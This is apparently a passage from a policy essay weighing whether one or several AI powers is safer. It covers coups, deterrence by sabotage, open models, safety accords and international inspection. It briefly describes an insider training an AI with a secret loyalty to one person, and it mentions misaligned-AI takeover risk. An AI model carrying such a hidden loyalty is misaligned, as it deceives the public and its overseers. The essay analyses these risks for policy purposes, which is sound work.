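In one of the model's examples, the lag is measured in months while attacks and defences take days, and the chance of a single dominant system is at least 92%. The model describes AI systems that attack automatically and cannot bargain, whereas governments can negotiate and have nuclear weapons. It therefore does not necessarily predict American dominance, even though Chinese laboratories are roughly six to nine months behind American ones. A country that wants several powers to last should still worry about large gaps between them and invest in defences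 it can deploy quickly.

### Coups and lasting domination

Fewer developers would also mean fewer people able to stop a developer that abused its power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if Western countries merged their efforts to build artificial general intelligence into a single project, presumably under the American government. China's projects would continue in this scenario, so it is less extreme than a world with only one AI power.

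Forethought, a research organisation, concludes that a single Western AI project is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. Without a competitor in the West, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to others. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Fewer independent experts would be able to expose wrongdoing.

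Those experts could do a lot to expose a planned coup. Someone inside the project might train its AI to have a secret loyalty, so that it seemed to serve the public but obeyed one person at a critical moment. A rival laboratory would have the skill to look for such a loyalty and a strong reason to report it.

Would-be dictators have always needed other people's help. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power and failed partly because troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. A leader with AI-controlled weapons and AI officials might need far fewer people to obey him, and could leave the same systems in charge after his death. If no foreign power had comparable AI, nobody outside the country could force him out either. Having several AI powers would make a worldwide dictatorship much harder to establish, but each of them could still become a dictatorship.

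Duettmann makes a similar argument about unchecked power, but Forethought also considers ways to limit it. A central project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, publish more about its risks, and accept legal limits on lobbying or owning media companies. Forethought considers these protections weaker than competition because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". Companies with rivals have to serve their customers or lose them, but a central project could repeal the policy.

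The effect on safety is less clear. A single Western project would end most racing between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. It could also combine computing power to gain a larger lead over China, then use that lead to slow down when the danger was greatest. But China might respond by centralising and speeding up its own work, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off chips. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

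One project would be easier to guard in some ways because it would have fewer security systems that could fail. For example, if hackers had a 30% chance of stealing a single project's model, but only a 20% chance against each of three separate projects, they would still have a 49% chance of stealing at least one of the three. But a single project could attract more determined attacks, and Forethought can't tell which effect would be larger.

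Forethought calls the overall question "very unclear" and lists several ways its best guess could be wrong. Regulation might fail to slow competing companies, for instance, or someone might design better safeguards for a central project. The most important possible error may be in its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, which it puts below 10%.

Suppose a single project cut the risk of AI taking over by a quarter but added three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. If the takeover risk were 8%, the project would remove two points of risk and add three. If it were 40%, the project would remove ten points and still add only three. So someone who shares Forethought's worries about coups could still prefer a single project if they thought misaligned AI was much more dangerous. Forethought also doubts that centralising would reduce the takeover risk much, so its conclusion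 depends less on how large that risk is.

### Deterrence between AI powers

Several AI powers might restrain one another by threatening sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin by secretly disrupting its training, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb its data centres. If every country expected this, none would try to dominate.

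The Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites in the Emirates showed that data centres are vulnerable. But attacking one in the United States or China would be far more dangerous because those countries, unlike the Emirates, have nuclear weapons.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND research institute question the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage would have to come first, based on a judgement about what a rival might soon be able to do. Wildeford (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, doubts that countries could see enough of each other's progress or reliably stop it. If Kaplan is right that better methods account for most of the recent growth in capability, a country could also make a dangerous advance without building anything a satellite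 could photograph.

The threat could also cause the war it is supposed to prevent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that uncertainty about who is close to AGI could prompt cyberattacks or physical strikes on data centres. If Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI using chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. On this view, the fear that one side is about to gain a decisive advantage is a major danger even if the fear is mistaken.

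Such mistakes have more chances to happen when there are more powers. Two countries make one pair of rivals, while five make ten. If each pair had a 1% chance of a serious crisis every year, two countries would have about a 10% chance of one within a decade, and five would have about a 63% chance. The 1% is invented and real crises would affect one another, but the number of pairs still grows quickly as countries are added. Deterrence is therefore a better argument for having two AI powers than for having ten, and it offers little direct help to a country like Portugal that couldn't sabotage anyone's project.

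### Many sellers without many frontier developers

Much of what dependent countries want doesn't require more frontier developers. An older open-weight model on Portuguese servers can write the Lisbon hospital's discharge letters, and Portugal can run it without joining the race to build the most capable AI.

Forethought describes how a single central project could still support many sellers. The project would do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to the frontier with private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. A related proposal aims to limit a leading project's advantage by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best model.

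Such a system would protect Portugal from a cutoff only if the companies held their own copies of the weights, in several countries. They would still depend on one developer for the next version. They could do little to check that developer unless they could examine its most advanced work before it used that work to gain power.

Sharing research can also affect the race between labs. Gan considers an ideal case in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No lab can get ahead, so all of them slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some findings secret, so moving faster still gives them some advantage. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings. Openness carries another risk if attack is easier than defence, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have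 downloaded it.

The case for many suppliers is therefore much stronger for models that are useful but not especially dangerous. An extra company offering last year's capabilities gives hospitals another choice and adds little to the danger at the frontier, although a competitor close behind the leaders could still make the leaders hurry.

### Common rules and independent inspectors

If the danger comes mostly from the lack of a common rule, several AI powers could reduce it by agreeing on one, without merging. In Gan's model, restraint by one lab helps much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

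Six leading American companies, including OpenAI, Google and the chip designer Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Gan notes that it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the labs develop AI. In his model, even forcing every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety research, instead of 5%, would lower the risk only from 75% to 54%, partly because the labs would race faster.

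MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, suggests a rule that would cover both American and Chinese models. A neutral body would set safety standards covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test every model before release. American websites and cloud companies could host a foreign open-weight model only if it passed, and China might adopt a similar system or use the American results. American and Chinese companies could then keep competing for customers, including in each other's countries.

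That would serve dependent countries well because they would keep both suppliers. But testing models before release would not stop a company from using a dangerous one internally, and MacCarthy's proposal doesn't set a common pace. Washington might also use safety certificates to exclude Chinese competitors. MacCarthy recommends that the two governments start by sharing information about risks and how to test for them, without expecting an agreement.

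On November 23, 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework, with independent oversight, to manage AI risks. He asked governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists the framework's proposed contents, which include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries that can't yet apply the rules. The next day, he told the Security Council that countries should also agree on how to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

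Guterres has also said that AI "cannot go faster than the capacity to control" its safety. A framework that enforced this would limit the speed of AI development, which the White House accord doesn't do. But his call isn't binding, and he leaves office at the end of December. In the industry, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

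The UN process gives a voice to countries that have no frontier developers. At its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. In Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that buyers should be able to shut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale". Her "kill switch", controlled by the buyer, would help if a foreign AI agent attacked a Barbadian bank, but not if the supplier cut Barbados off.

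Louis (2026), in *UN chief warns of humans handing power to machines*, reported that Guterres had told the General Assembly in September that the world was heading towards a multipolarity of "fractured markets and weakened institutions". Guterres preferred a "networked multipolarity". In AI, that could mean several countries developing their own models while accepting the same inspections.

An international inspector could itself become too powerful. If one body had to approve every large training run, whoever controlled it could favour some countries or spy on the rest. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a partial precedent. Its inspectors check nuclear material but don't run the reactors, and they report violations to member governments, which decide what to do. AI would be harder to inspect, because model weights are easy to copy and a dangerous improvement may be only an idea.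 The United States and China would also have to let foreigners examine some of their most valuable secrets.

### Evidence that would shift the balance

Some of these disagreements can be tested. Researchers could measure how long attackers with the best AI take to exploit a newly discovered software flaw, and how long defenders with the same AI take to find and fix it on most machines. If defenders consistently finished first, having several powerful developers would be much safer. Researchers could also test whether AI helps people detect and contain diseases faster than it helps them create new ones. Those tests would matter even more, because a single failure could be so deadly.

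Whether several AI powers are safer than one also partly depends on how often rivals find faults that a developer missed or hid. In June 2026, Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, which supports the case for outside checks. But Amazon was Anthropic's investor and supplier as well as a competitor, and British and American government testers have examined models without building rival ones. If government testers found nearly everything that competitors did, and could publish their findings without political interference, the world would need fewer competing developers to expose each other's faults.

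Companies' decisions could provide evidence about racing. If one company delayed a model for safety reasons and its competitors then delayed theirs, voluntary restraint would look more useful than it does in Gan's model. If the competitors rushed to take its customers, the case for a binding rule or fewer developers would be stronger. Governments would need to see internal records to tell whether a delay was due to safety concerns or an engineering problem.

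The most convincing evidence for a single project would be that an independent board blocked something the project's political leaders badly wanted, and the board members kept their jobs. Written safeguards alone would be much weaker evidence.

The United States and China could test inspections before relying on them. Each could hide some of its training runs and see how many the other's inspectors found. Missing one in three hidden runs might be tolerable if a dangerous system required many large runs, since inspectors would probably catch at least one. If a single run were enough, a country that wanted to cheat would have a one-in-three chance of going undetected.
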